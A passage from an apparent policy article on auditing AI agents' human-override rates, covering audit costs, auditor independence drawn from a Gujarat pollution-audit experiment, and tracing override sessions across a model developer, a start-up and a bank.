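At an assumed $200 an hour, the roughly 180 hours needed to recode 400 records would cost $36,000, which is trivial for any of the six companies. It would be a larger burden for a start-up, which would need a sample almost as large. An auditor would need about 330 records from a company with 2,000 overrides to match the precision of 400 records from a company with 2 million. Desai warns that expensive audits could exclude smaller developers. Regulators could accept a less precise estimate from them, at least if their agents can't do much harm.

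The developer will normally choose and pay the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. This criticism seems correct, though Desai's firm sells AI audits and might gain from stricter qualifications. Desai suggests that auditors disclose their commercial relationships and submit to independent quality reviews.

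Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that changing who pays auditors can make a large difference. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment there by Esther Duflo and colleagues, some auditors were instead randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central fund, while other staff repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions.

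The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the payment. Override codes also require more interpretation than pollution readings. But AI audits could adopt all of these changes. A regulator could assign the auditors, companies could pay into a common fund, and a second auditor could recode 50 of the same records without seeing the first auditor's results.

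### Sessions that span several companies

A model's developer can't see some overrides. Suppose a bank uses a payments agent that a start-up has built on Anthropic's Claude. The agent prepares a transfer to the wrong account, and a clerk rejects it in the bank's software. Anthropic sees a request to prepare a transfer, the start-up may see that the transfer didn't go through, and only the bank knows why the clerk rejected it. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from its business customers' software into sessions, and that a person may later review an agent's work without Anthropic knowing.

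One solution is to give each task an identifier that every company's software passes on and stores. OpenTelemetry already does this for ordinary software, so engineers can follow one request through many systems. Each company could keep its own part of the record, and an auditor with permission from all three could combine the parts.

The companies would also have to agree on who reports the override, or the public figures might include it three times or not at all. The simplest rule is probably for the company whose product the person was using, in this case the bank, to report it and send a copy to the other two. That would require new contracts, and a bank may not want to tell its suppliers about its mistakes. Until such arrangements exist, a model developer should publish override rates only for products in which it can see whole sessions, and state how much of its business those products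 represent.
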